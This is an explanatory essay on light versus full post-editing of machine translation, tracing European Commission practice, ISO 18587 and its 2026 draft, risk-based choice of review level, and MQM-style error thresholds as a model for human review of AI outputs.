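# Light and full post-editing as a model for matching human review of AI outputs to their use

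## What post-editing is and where the two levels came from

In post-editing, people correct machine translations, which may come from a dedicated translation system or a large language model. An uncorrected machine translation is called raw output. Buyers commonly order either light post-editing, which aims only for a text that readers can understand, or full post-editing, which aims for a text comparable to a human translation and good enough to publish.

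A lot of raw output never reaches a post-editor and doesn't need to. Someone who pastes a foreign news article into a translation app to learn roughly what it says is gisting, and O'Brien (2022) points out in *How to deal with errors in machine translation* that the mistakes may not need fixing for that purpose. Texts for publication or wide circulation usually do need fixing. Even when one sentence is accurate, the next may contain a serious error of meaning, an omission or an addition.

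A post-editor's basic task is to compare each source sentence with its machine translation, look for errors, decide how to fix them and make the changes. This differs from ordinary proofreading. Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra (2021) note in *A short guide to post-editing* that machines hardly ever make typing errors but do make mistakes of syntax and word choice that a human translator would almost never make. Some post-editors work from the translation alone, which is risky.

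The French instruction "Ne pas prendre ce médicament à jeun" tells a patient not to take a medicine on an empty stomach. Suppose one system translates it as "Not to take this medicine with the stomach empty", and another as "Take this medicine on an empty stomach". The first is clumsy, which is an error of style, but the patient will still do the right thing. The second tells the patient to do the opposite, which is an error of meaning. Because it reads well, an editor who looked only at the English would approve it and correct only the first.

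Mistakes of this sort turned up early. Evans (1986), in *Systran*, gives a real example from the European Commission, where Evans worked as a translator. The Commission's machine translation system, Systran, translated a French phrase into fluent English about the European Community's imports from developing countries, when the text was about its exports to them. Evans thought a good post-editor needed "the nose for a wrong 'un", an instinct for spotting sentences that look harmless but are completely wrong.

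### Rapid and conventional post-editing at the Commission

The Commission took up Systran in 1976, and its translators produced much of the early writing on the two levels. Wagner (1985), in *Rapid post-editing of Systran*, describes how the lighter level came about in the English Translation Division in Luxembourg, which began using French-to-English output in 1981. At first the division sent translators the raw output with the original and let them use or ignore it, as long as their translation was of normal quality. Later it left translators to request machine translation themselves, and very few did. Most found it slow and tedious to turn raw output into something they would put their name to.

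So in May 1982 the division let people requesting translations choose a faster service, "rapid post-editing", if they would accept lower quality. The division warned them to expect inaccuracies, grammatical mistakes and unclear phrasing, and gave selected users samples of what they were likely to receive. Of the thirty-five translators, thirteen volunteered for the work. All thirteen were experienced, and nobody revised their texts afterwards.

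Evans is more open about the motive for rapid post-editing. Post-editors could seldom bring the output up to an acceptable standard in the time a competent translator would have needed to start from scratch, but the developers wanted the system used so that they could get feedback. Rapid post-editing took less time and kept the system in use. The lighter level therefore began largely as a way to use a system that was not saving time with fuller editing, and only secondarily as a judgement about which texts could tolerate errors. The translators did make such judgements, though. Evans ruled out parliamentary speeches and legal texts, and thought the system suited minutes, statistics, and administrative and technical reports.

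Wagner (1985), in *Post-editing Systran*, compares full and rapid post-editing. Full post-editing was meant to produce text indistinguishable from human translation, and it could take as long as translating from scratch, or longer. Rapid post-editing was "a cursory correction" of the most serious errors, which made the text reasonably comprehensible and accurate but did not guarantee quality. Wagner also cites an article by the linguist Anne-Marie Löffler-Laurian whose title pairs *post-édition rapide* with *post-édition conventionnelle*. Both pairs correspond closely to what the industry now sells as light and full post-editing.

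In a page of advice dated May 1984, Wagner told rapid post-editors to aim for four pages an hour and to correct only what was nonsensical or wrong and, if time allowed, what was ambiguous. They still had to read each paragraph of the original first, because Wagner considered it dangerous to correct the raw output without it. They also had to mark every text as rapid-post-edited machine translation, preferably on every page, so that later readers would know how little it had been checked.

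Hardly anyone ordered the service. Rapid post-editing accounted for 2 per cent of the division's French-to-English workload in 1982 and 4 per cent in the first part of 1983. Evans counted 605 pages in all of 1985, though the volunteers could have handled about 150 a week. This was partly because many Commission staff already read French and English. Wagner gives another reason, which is relevant to any scheme of this kind. The person who ordered a translation was often a middleman, who would pass it on to the national representatives on a committee. A middleman could accept lower quality but could not be sure that the committee members would, especially without knowing the target language well enough to judge the text.

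Demand grew once electronic mail made machine translation easy to reach. By 1998 Commission staff were requesting around 260,000 pages of it a year, according to Senez (1998), in *Post-editing Service for Machine Translation Users at the European Commission*. Most requests came from administrators rather than linguists. A new rapid post-editing service had started in 1994, staffed mainly by freelance translators, and under the contracts signed in 1998 a post-edited page cost slightly more than half as much as a translated one. Senez considered the service a sound choice on three conditions:

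- the customer needs the text urgently
- the text will serve some temporary purpose and is not for publication
- the customer fully understands how the post-editor will produce it

Politically sensitive and legislative documents were always to get top-quality treatment. Senez also saw a danger that a text edited only for readability might be "comprehensible but not what the original means". A rapidly edited text could be awkward, but it had to be free of errors that might mislead a reader on a point of substance.

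### Guidelines in 2010 and a standard in 2017

The two levels spread beyond the Commission without agreement on exactly where the boundary between them lay. The Translation Automation User Society (TAUS), an industry association, issued guidelines for both in 2010. Under these guidelines, the meaning must be correct at both levels, but only full post-editing includes improving the style. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 18587, its standard for post-editing, in April 2017.

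ISO's *Translation services* (2017) defines light post-editing as work "to obtain a merely comprehensible text", without trying to make it comparable to human translation. Full post-editing is work "to obtain a product comparable to a product obtained by human translation". Under the standard's general clause, the choice between them depends on the purpose of the translation and the client's requirements.

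Taken literally, the definition of light post-editing requires only a comprehensible text, so it would allow the English sentence that tells the patient to take the medicine on an empty stomach. ISO can hardly have intended this, since the general clause lists checking accuracy among the purposes of all post-editing. But a client who copies only the definition into a contract has asked for less than the Commission promised with its "quick and dirty" service in the 1980s.

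A second limit is that the standard's scope restricts its requirements to full post-editing. Light post-editing gets a single page in Annex B, which is labelled "informative", meaning that it offers guidance and sets no requirements. Translation companies can be certified against the standard, as Crossley explains in *ISO 18587*, a summary for the Association of Translation Companies, a British trade body. A certificate is therefore evidence of how a company handles full post-editing, but not of how it handles the cheaper light level, where a buyer probably has more reason to worry.

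O'Brien has broader doubts about the two definitions. What counts as an essential fix will differ between organisations, and "merely comprehensible" seems hard to measure. Comparing the full level to human translation assumes that human translation is always good, which it isn't. Professional translators also generally do not want to agree to merely comprehensible work, and clients do not like to admit that they paid for only a light edit.

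One of O'Brien's examples shows how the word "light" can confuse the amount of editing with the quality of the result. In a raw machine-translated sentence, inspectors say that pre-school teachers "could be training" to bring foreign languages into "early learn settings". Changing "training" to "trained" and "learn" to "learning" takes a few seconds and produces a sentence that meets the full standard, yet a post-editor following the light guidelines would probably have left both errors alone. Elsewhere the raw output is so muddled that even a light result takes real rewriting. The levels therefore make sense only as names for the quality of the finished text, since the effort needed to reach them depends on the raw output. Still, Rico Pérez (2024), in *Re-thinking Machine Translation Post-Editing Guidelines*, finds that the division blurs in real projects because translators struggle to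 tell essential changes from changes they would merely prefer.

### The 2026 draft and language models

ISO wrote the 2017 standard before large language models became common translation tools. The standard does not cover how translation software works, because ISO considered the systems to be changing too fast. Its rules apply only after the software has produced its raw output, which has made the standard fairly easy to extend to new kinds of software. A revision that began in October 2023 does so.

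The draft, ISO/DIS 18587:2026, replaces "machine translation" in the title with "non-human translation". Crossley reports that the group revising the standard wanted the new term to cover generative AI and large language models. At the time of Crossley's summary, the group had given up on changing the title because ISO's rules did not allow it in an existing standard, but the 2026 draft has the new title. The scope has also changed, from "full, human post-editing" in the 2017 edition to just "human post-editing" in the draft, which BSI, the British standards body, posted for comment as *Translation services. Post-editing of non-human translation output. Requirements*.

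It would be easy to conclude that light post-editing now has requirements of its own, and the evidence for that is thin. The draft is on sale, from 112.80 euros, and the public information about its contents consists mainly of a table of contents and Crossley's summary, which describes an earlier stage of the work. The table, in DIN's *Übersetzungsdienstleistungen* (2026), from the German standards institute, still lists light post-editing as an informative annex, now Annex E. Other entries show where the revision has put its weight:

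- Clause 6, on customer requirements, contains the project specifications, the agreement between client and provider, and the types and levels of post-editing.
- Clause 7 takes the work from a check on whether the text is suitable, with a suitability analysis in Annex C, through to delivery and feedback.
- Annex A describes machine translation, generative AI and large language models.
- Annex G, on a subject with no annex in 2017, deals with software that estimates the quality of a translation.

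The most telling of these is that the draft places the levels in Clause 6, with what the customer wants. In 2017 they appeared in the general remarks on the post-editing process. The move fits Crossley's account, in which light and full post-editing both remain, the customer's specifications guide the choice between them, and the standard gives more attention to analysing needs and assessing risk.

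The new edition does not appear to be out as of early December 2026, although the latest public status entries date from September. Crossley expected publication in October 2026, but that was already unrealistic when the German public enquiry opened, since DIN's *Translation services* (2026) gives the enquiry dates as 11 September to 11 November. According to ISO's August bulletin (2026), a draft at this stage needs approval from at least 75 per cent of the ISO member bodies that vote, and then a confirmation vote on a final draft. Until that process ends, contracts and certificates can rely only on the 2017 edition.

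In both the Luxembourg service of 1982 and the ISO drafts, the purpose of a text decides how thoroughly a person checks it, and the people paying for the work and the people doing it agree on the quality before anyone starts. The depth of checking, here called the review level, can be none, light, full, or full with a second reviewer. This approach does not depend on the text being a translation, so it could plausibly be used to organise human review of other AI outputs. However, someone must know in advance what the eventual readers need from the text, and the Commission's middlemen often could not be sure.

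## Choosing the review level from the use and the possible harm

The Commission's middlemen had to choose a level of quality for readers whose needs they could only guess. Anyone who sets up a review scheme is in much the same position, but can guess less by asking six questions about a text before anyone edits it.

- Who will read it? A specialist may spot a wrong figure that a member of the public would believe. Numbers matter too, since one error can harm every reader.
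- What will they do on the strength of it? Somebody deciding whether a foreign report is worth a proper translation can put up with almost anything. Somebody about to take a tablet or sign a contract can't.
- Can they notice an error, and can they undo it? The reader of a fluent mistranslation may find out only after taking the tablet. A patient talking to a nurse can at least ask again.
- How long will the text stay in use? A chat message is usually forgotten by the next day, but a manual may guide people for ten years. Someone may also put an old text to a more demanding use than its reviewer had in mind.
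- Does the reader know that a machine produced it? Wagner's post-editors marked their pages for this reason. A warned reader can double-check a surprising sentence, though the warning is little help to someone with no means of checking.
- How well does the system handle the language? In healthcare, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, point out that the tools perform poorly in languages with few resources, and that human translators for those languages are scarce as well.

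The quality of the system in a given language mostly affects how likely an error is, while the other answers mostly affect how much harm an error would do.

Rico Pérez recounts a simpler rule from guidelines that Allen published in 2003. They assigned light post-editing to "inbound" texts, which an organisation will not publish, and full post-editing to "outbound" texts, which it will circulate more widely. The rule is easy to apply because people usually know whether they intend to publish something. But it judges the possible harm by the audience, and the Commission's own documents show that this can lead to serious mistakes.

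### The Commission's text categories

The European Commission's *Translation Quality Info Sheets for Contractors* (2017) divide the texts that its translation service handles into four categories:

- Category A is legal documents, including EU laws, papers in legal proceedings, tenders and contracts.
- Category B is policy and administrative documents, such as reports and consultation papers.
- Category C is information for the public, such as press releases, brochures and web pages.
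- Category D is incoming material, mostly legislation and correspondence from member states.

The categories need different kinds of quality, not just different degrees of care. Biel (2017) explains in *Quality in institutional EU translation* that accuracy comes first in EU laws because every language version has the same legal force. Requirements for clarity and naturalness are highest for public information. A translator may rearrange sentences and adapt the headline in a press release, but must keep the original sentence boundaries in a regulation.

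Category D fits the inbound rule poorly. The info sheets describe its documents as "for internal use", with public use possible in some circumstances, so the rule would suggest light post-editing or none. Yet these documents "often feed directly into legislative drafts". An official who relies on a mistranslated letter from a national authority could carry the mistake into a proposal for a law, which would affect far more people than a badly translated brochure. The European Commission therefore requires an accurate translation and thorough terminology research. Some category A documents also have very few readers. A letter of formal notice, for instance, goes to one party in a legal dispute, but the outcome may depend on its content.

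The Commission also checks its translations after delivery. Biel reports that it aims to keep its correction rate below 0.5 per cent. This rate is the number of translations it formally corrected in a year, divided by the number from that year and the previous two that it could have corrected. The rate is a useful check on the service as a whole but a poor guide to individual texts, because it gives a corrected law the same weight as a corrected report and leaves out errors that nobody notices.

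Light post-editing has no obvious place in this scheme. EU laws, policy documents and press releases must all be fit for publication. The European Commission's machine translation service, eTranslation, produced 763.5 million pages in 2024, or about 2 million a day, according to the Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025). The Commission says this raw output is used to get the general idea of a document or to give its translators a starting point for a high-quality text. The first use calls for no review and the second for full review, with nothing like the old rapid service in between.

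Staff can classify a text by document type quickly, without reading it closely, but this works less well when the type gives little sign of the danger. Greenall and Schmidt-Melbye (2024), in *Perceptions and management of risk*, studied the translation of a Norwegian health app into English and found that its informal, conversational text gave translators little indication of the risks. They suggest making risk a compulsory category for source texts in high-risk fields. In practice, the person ordering the translation would have to state the risk, so the translator would not have to infer it from the tone.

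### Risk classes and decision trees

Models from translation studies start from the possible harm instead of the type of document. Canfora and Ottmann (2015), in *Risikomanagement für Übersetzungen*, based theirs on ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management. They focused mainly on technical documentation, where the aims are to comply with regulations and to limit product safety risks and the manufacturer's liability. They argued that the translation process should match the risk of the text.

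Nitzke, Hansen-Schirra and Canfora (2019), in *Risk management and post-editing competence*, applied the idea to post-editing. Before the work starts, someone lists what a failed translation could do to the translator, the agency, the client and the end user. The possibilities run from a misunderstanding or a damaged reputation to lawsuits, injury and death. The client or project manager then estimates how likely each is, decides which risks are tolerable, and sorts the texts into classes:

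| Risk class | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| Low | Raw output or light post-editing |
| High | Full post-editing |
| Very high | Full post-editing with further checks such as revision, or no machine translation if that is not enough |

For the riskiest texts, Nitzke and colleagues add, human translation may turn out cheaper than machine translation plus all the checking.

They also noticed that the texts that look best suited to machine translation are often the riskiest. Warning messages, for example, are repetitive and follow strict conventions, which normally makes text easier to machine-translate. Writers keep them that way because a misunderstanding could hurt someone. A manager who chose the review level by how good the raw output looked would probably give the warnings the lightest edit.

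The criteria form a decision tree, and the order of its questions affects how much review a text gets. The first questions are whether machine translation is acceptable, given the type of text and the risks, and whether a suitable and secure system exists. The next question is how many people will read the text. A text with only one or a few readers may get light post-editing or none, and only texts with more readers go on to the questions about quality and risk. A hospital's letter to a single patient could therefore get no review, unless someone had already ruled out machine translation at the start.

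The end of the tree has a similar problem. There, light post-editing becomes more suitable if the source text is in controlled language, meaning that the writer followed fixed rules to keep it simple and consistent. The reason given is that the raw output should be better. But the same article cites an experiment by Marzouk and Hansen-Schirra in which controlled language made no difference to the output of neural systems, which had by then replaced older methods in many products. People often write warnings under such rules, so this step could cancel the caution that the authors recommend for them.

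Five years later, Nitzke, Canfora and colleagues (2024), in *Decisions in projects using machine translation and post-editing*, compared the tree with practice. They interviewed 19 people who make these decisions at translation companies and in-house language departments, mostly in Germany. On a scale from 0 to 4, the interviewees rated the required quality of the translation 3.6 on average, risks in the source text 2.93, and the number of readers only 1.2. Light post-editing was rare. Seven interviewees always used full post-editing, four very seldom used light post-editing, and six used it only if a client asked for it.

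The revised model has four questions:

1. Is the source text suitable?
2. Is the machine translation reliable?
3. What is the purpose of the final text?
4. What quality does it need?

The number of readers is no longer a criterion, and risk is now considered when deciding whether the source text is suitable for machine translation. A text that is too risky is therefore not machine translated. The choice between light and full post-editing depends on purpose and expected quality.

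This sensibly describes the expensive end of the market, where Nitzke and colleagues found their interviewees. Fourteen of the 19 used machine translation in less than a fifth of their projects or not at all, and they did not sell raw output. If nearly every text gets a full edit, its readership and life span can hardly affect the choice. The interviews are much weaker evidence about an organisation with a million pages and enough reviewers for a few thousand, which has to leave most of its texts unedited and needs a way to pick the ones that matter.

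Many of the interviewees' remarks about risk concerned confidentiality, which is best kept out of the choice of review level. If someone pastes a secret document into an insecure online system, editing the output will not undo the leak. Confidentiality should instead determine which system people may use, if any.

In all these models, one level of review applies to the whole document. In *Risk management in translation*, Pym (2025) argues for spending more effort on the parts of a text where the stakes are high. In a medicine leaflet, a reviewer would spend most of the time on the dose and the warnings, and little on a paragraph about the manufacturer. Pym adopted the word "stakes" after the interpreting scholar Daniel Gile objected that calling part of a text "high-risk" means little unless we know who will receive it and over what period.

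Pym allows that a mistake in an unimportant passage can still give someone grounds to challenge the translator's credibility. There is also little evidence yet that teaching the approach improves translations. Pym cites a study in which professionals worked more economically than novices in high-risk situations, but also a small master's project in which learning about risk management did not make students translate better. Still, dividing a document this way seems an easy improvement on giving every paragraph the same attention, as long as the reviewer reads enough of the text to find the important parts.

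### The suitability analysis in the ISO draft

The 2017 ISO standard raised the question of whether a source text was suitable for machine translation, but Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra complain that it did not explain how to answer it. The 2026 draft addresses that gap with a suitability check and an annex, which Crossley describes as help for project managers deciding whether post-editing is suitable for a text.

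The provider's decision about whether a text is suitable for post-editing is separate from the customer's choice of level. Safety warnings, for example, may be feasible to post-edit but still be a poor candidate for the light level. Crossley does not list the criteria for suitability. If a provider checks only feasibility, the choice of level falls to a customer who may not be able to read the translation. The provider can reduce that risk by going through the six questions with the customer and recording the answers in the specifications.

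### A break-even calculation

Risk classes still leave open how much harm justifies the dearer edit. A simple calculation gives a rough answer. In this invented example, full editing of a short text costs 25 euros more than light editing, and it cuts the chance of a serious error from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The extra money therefore buys a reduction of 1.5 percentage points, or 0.015. If a serious error would cause harm worth *H* euros, full editing prevents 0.015 × *H* euros of harm on average. It pays when

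0.015 × *H* > 25, which means *H* > 25 / 0.015, or about 1,670 euros.

If a translation error in a hotel review persuades a guest that the hotel has a heated pool, the disappointment amounts to perhaps 100 euros of harm. Full editing would cost 25 euros and prevent an average of 1.50 euros of harm, so it would be a waste of money. But if an error in a leaflet that gives the dose of a medicine could put a patient in hospital, at a cost of 50,000 euros in treatment and suffering, full editing would prevent an average of 750 euros of harm, thirty times what it costs.

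*H* has to include the harm to everyone who relies on the text for as long as it is in use. If the hotel review stays online for years and misleads twenty guests, the harm comes to 2,000 euros and full editing becomes worthwhile. Readership and life span therefore affect the decision, even though the German interviewees gave readership so little weight. Full editing is less worthwhile when someone is likely to catch an error before it does harm. If pharmacists noticed half of the serious errors in the leaflet before anyone took the medicine, the break-even point would double to about 3,330 euros, but the leaflet's potential harm would still be far above that.

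The same method can show whether to add a second reviewer. Suppose this costs another 40 euros and cuts the chance of a serious error from 0.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The break-even point is 40 / 0.004, or 10,000 euros, so the leaflet should have a second reviewer. Each level should be compared with the one just below it, because comparing the second reviewer with no review would credit that reviewer with errors the first would have caught.

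### Uncertain probabilities and harms that are hard to price

The weakness of this approach is that hardly anyone knows the error probabilities, and measuring them takes a lot of work because serious errors are rare. If an office checked 100 lightly edited texts and the true rate of serious errors was 2 per cent, it would still have a 13 per cent chance of finding none, and might conclude that light editing was perfectly safe.

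A partial solution is to try a wide range of probabilities and see whether the decision changes. The table below, also with invented figures, gives the average harm in euros that full editing would prevent. The extra cost is still 25 euros.

| Text and harm from a serious error | Error rate falls by 0.2 points | Falls by 1.5 points | Falls by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel review, 100 euros | 0.20 | 1.50 | 5 |
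| Rental contract, 5,000 euros | 10 | 75 | 250 |
| Dosage leaflet, 50,000 euros | 100 | 750 | 2,500 |

The leaflet is worth full editing at any of these error rates, and the hotel review never is. The decision depends on the error rate only for the rental contract, so it would make sense to spend money on measuring the rate for contracts.

Pym is wary of this kind of arithmetic. Translators rarely draw up a table of gains, losses and probabilities. They sense from long experience that a passage needs a second look. That seems right for a translator in the middle of a sentence, but when a manager writes rules for thousands of texts, other people need to see the assumptions so they can challenge them.

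Pricing the harm is also difficult, because there is no agreed price for a death or for a patient's loss of trust in a hospital. This matters less for the most serious harms, since the calculation only requires judging whether the harm exceeds a fairly modest sum. A dangerous overdose, for example, is clearly worse than losing 1,670 euros. Humiliation, confusion and wasted time are harder to judge, because reasonable people could disagree about whether they exceed that sum. It is probably safest to require at least full post-editing for any text that could lead to an injury, whatever the result of the calculation.

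The result also depends on whose losses count. In the 2019 model, an organisation's willingness to take risks influences which risks it tolerates. That is reasonable when a hotel chain risks its own reputation, but much less so when the organisation saves the 25 euros and somebody else gets the wrong dose. Several of the German interviewees said that clients decide whether to use machine translation, and a client may never meet the people who rely on the translation.

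In Catalonia, the official status of a language influenced how much review public-health translations received more than the possible harm did. *Should raw machine translation be used for public-health information?*, by Pym, Ayvazyan and Prioleau, examines how the Catalan health service's website presented information about COVID-19 vaccination in 2021 and 2022. Catalan government bodies employ qualified translators for some languages, but for languages without official status they increasingly rely on free online machine translation with no human correction. The health service used Google Translate for these languages, although readers needed the same facts about vaccination in any language.

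In an emergency, the alternative to raw output may be no translation at all, and a rough text with a clear warning could well be better than nothing. That supports the health service's choice to publish raw output, but only at first. A small editing bill is easy to justify for vaccination advice that stays online for months and has many readers, and the health service could have had the most important pages corrected while the raw versions were in use.

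## Agreeing the quality threshold before work starts

People who sell and study post-editing disagree about what "light" and "full" mean, so choosing one of them doesn't fully settle the quality threshold. Hu and Cadwell (2016), in *A Comparative Study of Post-editing Guidelines*, compared five published sets of guidelines. All five require an accurate message at the light level, but they differ on style at the full level. TAUS and Lee Densmer, a manager at the translation company Moravia, expect the result to match a human translation. The researchers O'Brien and Mesa-Lao expect only medium quality and would leave clumsy style alone. A buyer who orders full post-editing without defining it could therefore get either level of quality.

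Densmer also complains that many clients want the quality of full post-editing at the price and speed of the light level. That misunderstanding is less likely if both sides have written down what each price buys, and Hu and Cadwell advise clients and providers to draw up their own guidelines together before the job. The most useful thing to put in them is a quality threshold, which is a limit on the number and severity of errors in the delivered text. To check a text against it, an evaluator needs to know:

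- which types of error count
- how to grade their severity
- how many penalty points each error costs
- how many points a text can have and still pass
- which parts of the text to check

ISO gives guidance on agreeing the quality threshold in advance but doesn't require it. Annex D of its 2017 post-editing standard, which covers client agreements and project specifications, is labelled informative, like the annex on light post-editing. Before delivery, the provider's project manager confirms that the work meets the specifications, which is easy to do if they are vague.

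In 2024 ISO published ISO 5060, a guide to evaluating translations of all kinds, including raw machine translation and post-edited text. It covers error types, penalty points, sampling and disputes. Balbo points out in *ISO 5060:2024*, a summary for the Association of Translation Companies, that the standard is only guidance and that providers cannot get a certificate for following it. ISO accepts an email or oral agreement as an agreement between client and provider. A buyer who wants an enforceable error limit should put it in the contract.

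### Error types, severities and weights

Much of ISO 5060's approach comes from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for counting and grading translation errors that grew out of an EU-funded project in 2014. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) sets out its current form. MQM has seven main types of error, including accuracy, style and suitability for the audience. Each has subtypes, such as mistranslations, omissions and additions under accuracy. Clients pick only the types that matter for their texts.

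The evaluator marks each error and gives it a severity, which carries a number of penalty points. The usual settings are:

- **Neutral, 0 points:** a change the evaluator would merely prefer, or a fault that isn't the translator's.
- **Minor, 1 point:** an error with a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is.
- **Major, 5 points:** an error that seriously affects the use or meaning of the text, or that appears in a very prominent place.
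- **Critical, 25 points:** an error that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or that risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

The neutral grade is particularly handy for post-editing, because an evaluator can point out a clumsy phrase without costing the post-editor anything.

Clients can also give each error type a weight, which multiplies the points. Lommel and colleagues suggest a higher weight for accuracy in legal texts and for style in marketing. Weights can also make light and full post-editing two settings of one scorecard. For light post-editing, the client sets the weight for style to zero. The awkward "Not to take this medicine with the stomach empty" then loses no points, while the mistranslation "Take this medicine on an empty stomach" loses 25 points at either level. The two sentences therefore get different scores, although ISO's definition of light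 post-editing does not distinguish between them.

The definition of a critical error needs the most care. ISO classifies an error as minor if it does not prevent a translation from fulfilling its intended purpose, major if it can, and critical if it does. This works for a dosage leaflet, whose purpose is to get people to take the right dose, but less well for a text with a modest purpose. If an office orders a translation of a complaint letter just to decide which department should handle it, a mistranslated allegation against a named person would not stop the letter from reaching the right department, but it could seriously harm that person if somebody later read the translation as evidence.

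MQM's definition covers harm directly, but it gives a company's embarrassment the same severity as a patient's injury. For review schemes that protect readers, it is safer to call an error critical if it could cause serious harm to the reader or to someone the text concerns. A client that also wants to treat brand damage as critical can list it separately.

An error's severity depends on the passage it occurs in as well as its type. The scheme for institutional translation from Transius, the University of Geneva's translation research centre, sorts errors into 14 types. Its *quality metrics* link penalty points per 1,000 words to the levels of quality that professional translators would expect. Under this scheme, a punctuation error can have a critical effect on the meaning of a sensitive passage and no significant effect elsewhere. For example, a misplaced decimal point in a dose could be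 critical. The evaluator therefore has to know what the text is for, as well as both languages.

The parties also need to agree how to count repeated errors. Transius penalises a repeated mistake in meaning or terminology only once in the same text, and ISO leaves the choice open. Counting once is fair to a post-editor who misunderstood one term, but a reader who sees the wrong dose on five pages has five chances to act on it, and may trust it more because it is repeated. Counting every occurrence seems better for accuracy errors in risky texts.

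### A worked example and the rule on critical errors

Suppose a client and a provider agree on weights of 1, 5 and 25, treat all error types equally, and allow 10 points per 1,000 words. Lommel and colleagues use this limit as an example, and it is equivalent to ten minor errors or two major ones. An evaluator checks 2,000 words of medicine leaflets and finds six minor errors and two major ones. The score is

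(6 × 1 + 2 × 5) / 2 = 16 / 2 = 8 points per 1,000 words,

so the text passes. A pharmacist then looks at one of the major errors and sees that it reverses a dose, telling patients to halve an amount they should double. The evaluator changes its rating to critical, and the score becomes

(6 × 1 + 1 × 5 + 1 × 25) / 2 = 36 / 2 = 18 points per 1,000 words.

Now the text fails.

The formula gave the right answer here, but only because the sample was short. An otherwise perfect sample of 2,500 words with one critical error scores exactly 10 and passes. An otherwise perfect sample of 10,000 words could contain four reversed doses and still pass. Lommel and colleagues mention a looser limit of 28 points for technical help that users write for each other. Under that limit, a sample of just 1,000 words could pass with a critical error.

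Public buyers' formulas dilute errors in the same way. In *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation explains how it marks contractors' work out of 100. An evaluator checks a random sample, scores each minor error 50, each major error 150 and each critical error 1,500, and multiplies each score by a weight for the type of error. The deduction is the total divided by the number of characters in the sample, times 100. If the weight is 1, a critical error in 1,500 characters, roughly a page, takes off all 100 points, but the same error in 15,000 characters takes off only 10. The Parliament defines a critical error as one that makes the content unfit for use, so a text with a mark of 90 could be unfit for use.

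The weights are also a choice. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) uses 10 points for a critical error instead of 25. With that weight, the leaflets with the reversed dose would score 10.5 and fail by half a point. With one fewer minor error, they would pass. The researchers compared several sets of weights and found that this set gave the most stable rankings of translations. That is a good reason to use it in research, but it has no bearing on whether a leaflet is safe.

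Weighting critical errors more heavily only raises the number of words needed to hide one in the average. A separate rule that one critical error fails the delivery, whatever the average, works better, and Lommel and colleagues report that many quality systems already have one. Averages suit faults that readers can tolerate in small numbers, such as awkward sentences and misspellings, but not an error such as a wrong dose, which can harm a patient however good the other pages are.

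With this rule, the result can depend on how one person grades one sentence, and evaluators are least reliable at that level. According to Lommel and colleagues, two qualified linguists often disagree about where an error in a sentence begins, what type it is and how severe it is. After training, they agree more over larger samples. Lommel and colleagues blame the ambiguity of language more than the evaluators, which seems fair, but the parties to a contract still have to settle on a rating. The provider also has an interest in having an error called major rather than critical, since a critical rating may mean redoing the job without pay.

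The simplest precaution is for the agreement to list examples of critical errors. For a medicine leaflet, these might include a wrong dose, a reversed instruction, a missing warning and a wrong medicine name. Balbo gives the example of a wrong number in a medical translation, which client and provider could classify as critical. A second evaluator can then rule on cases the list does not cover. The American Translators Association has two reviewers mark each candidate's work in its certification exam, because the passages are only about 250 words long. A second opinion on a few disputed sentences would cost very little.

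### Setting the limit for different kinds of text

A limit of 10 points has no special status. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a client for legal translation might allow only 5 points per 1,000 words, compared with the 28 for user-written help. As percentages, these limits are hard to tell apart, because 5 points means a score of 99.5 and 28 points means 97.2. MQM therefore has a way to stretch the scale so that the pass mark is always the same convenient number:

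score = 100 − points per 1,000 words × (100 − pass mark) / limit

With a pass mark of 85, the leaflets that had 8 points before the pharmacist looked at them would fail under the legal limit, with a score of 76, but pass under the limit for user-written help, with a score of about 96. The stretched scale is easier to read, but a buyer can learn almost nothing from a score of 96 without knowing which limit was used.

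Nunziatini and Marg (2020), in *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels*, describe how their team sets error limits with clients at Welocalize, a large translation company where the team supports more than 30 big customers. They first group texts by type and purpose and prepare a standard set of checks for each group. For reviews and comments written by users, for example, the checks might cover only whether the meaning is accurate. They then go through the error types with the client, add or remove some, and agree on how many minor and major errors of each type are acceptable. The limits depend on the type of content, its purpose and how quickly it will go out of date. The linguists who later check the work use the same list, so post-editors know in advance what will count against them.

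Nunziatini and Marg give three cases:

- One client had a fixed budget for translating a knowledge base, a collection of support articles. Light post-editing suited it, except that the client wanted product names to stay in English. The machine sometimes translated names it did not know, and the usual instructions for light editing did not cover this. Welocalize added a check on product names, gave the post-editors a list, and still sold the work as light.
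- Another client wanted accurate and usable online help without polished style or long terminology research, which Welocalize calls medium post-editing. The client also insisted on the formal form of address. In Spanish, the raw output had "Si lo deseas, cambia", an informal way of saying "If you like, change", and post-editors had to make it "Si lo desea, cambie". The raw version would have passed the usual medium checks.
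- The third client needed translations of the text in a software interface and its user guidance. Welocalize would normally have recommended medium post-editing, but the client wanted the text to reflect its brand, including its preferred terms, punctuation and tone. That took so much more work that Welocalize classed the job as full post-editing.

Under the same label, all three clients would have received something they didn't want or paid for something they didn't need. The cases come from the company's own experience and are good evidence that clients' wishes do not fit into two levels. Nunziatini and Marg do not report how many errors were left or whether readers were better off, so the cases are not evidence that negotiated limits produce safer texts.

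Many clients find this kind of negotiation difficult. A client's person in charge of machine translation may know little about measuring quality, so Nunziatini and Marg show clients samples of their own text edited to different levels. They also find that clients tend to buy a process, such as post-editing followed by a second person's review, when they need a particular level of quality. In regulated fields such as life sciences, other standards can make those extra steps compulsory. A client can easily verify the process by asking for two signatures, but two people can both miss a reversed dose. A client with a serious text should therefore specify both the extra reviewer and the error limit.

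A client can also use a record of past evaluations to set the limit. Lommel and colleagues describe an organisation whose evaluators had marked errors for years but judged each translation as a whole. Some translations failed with two or three errors, while others passed with twenty. The organisation worked out roughly how many errors had separated acceptable from unacceptable work, tried various error weights until the scores came close to that line, and tested the result on new translations. It kept asking evaluators whether the score matched their own impression. This takes less work than starting from theory, and the evaluators are more likely to accept the result.

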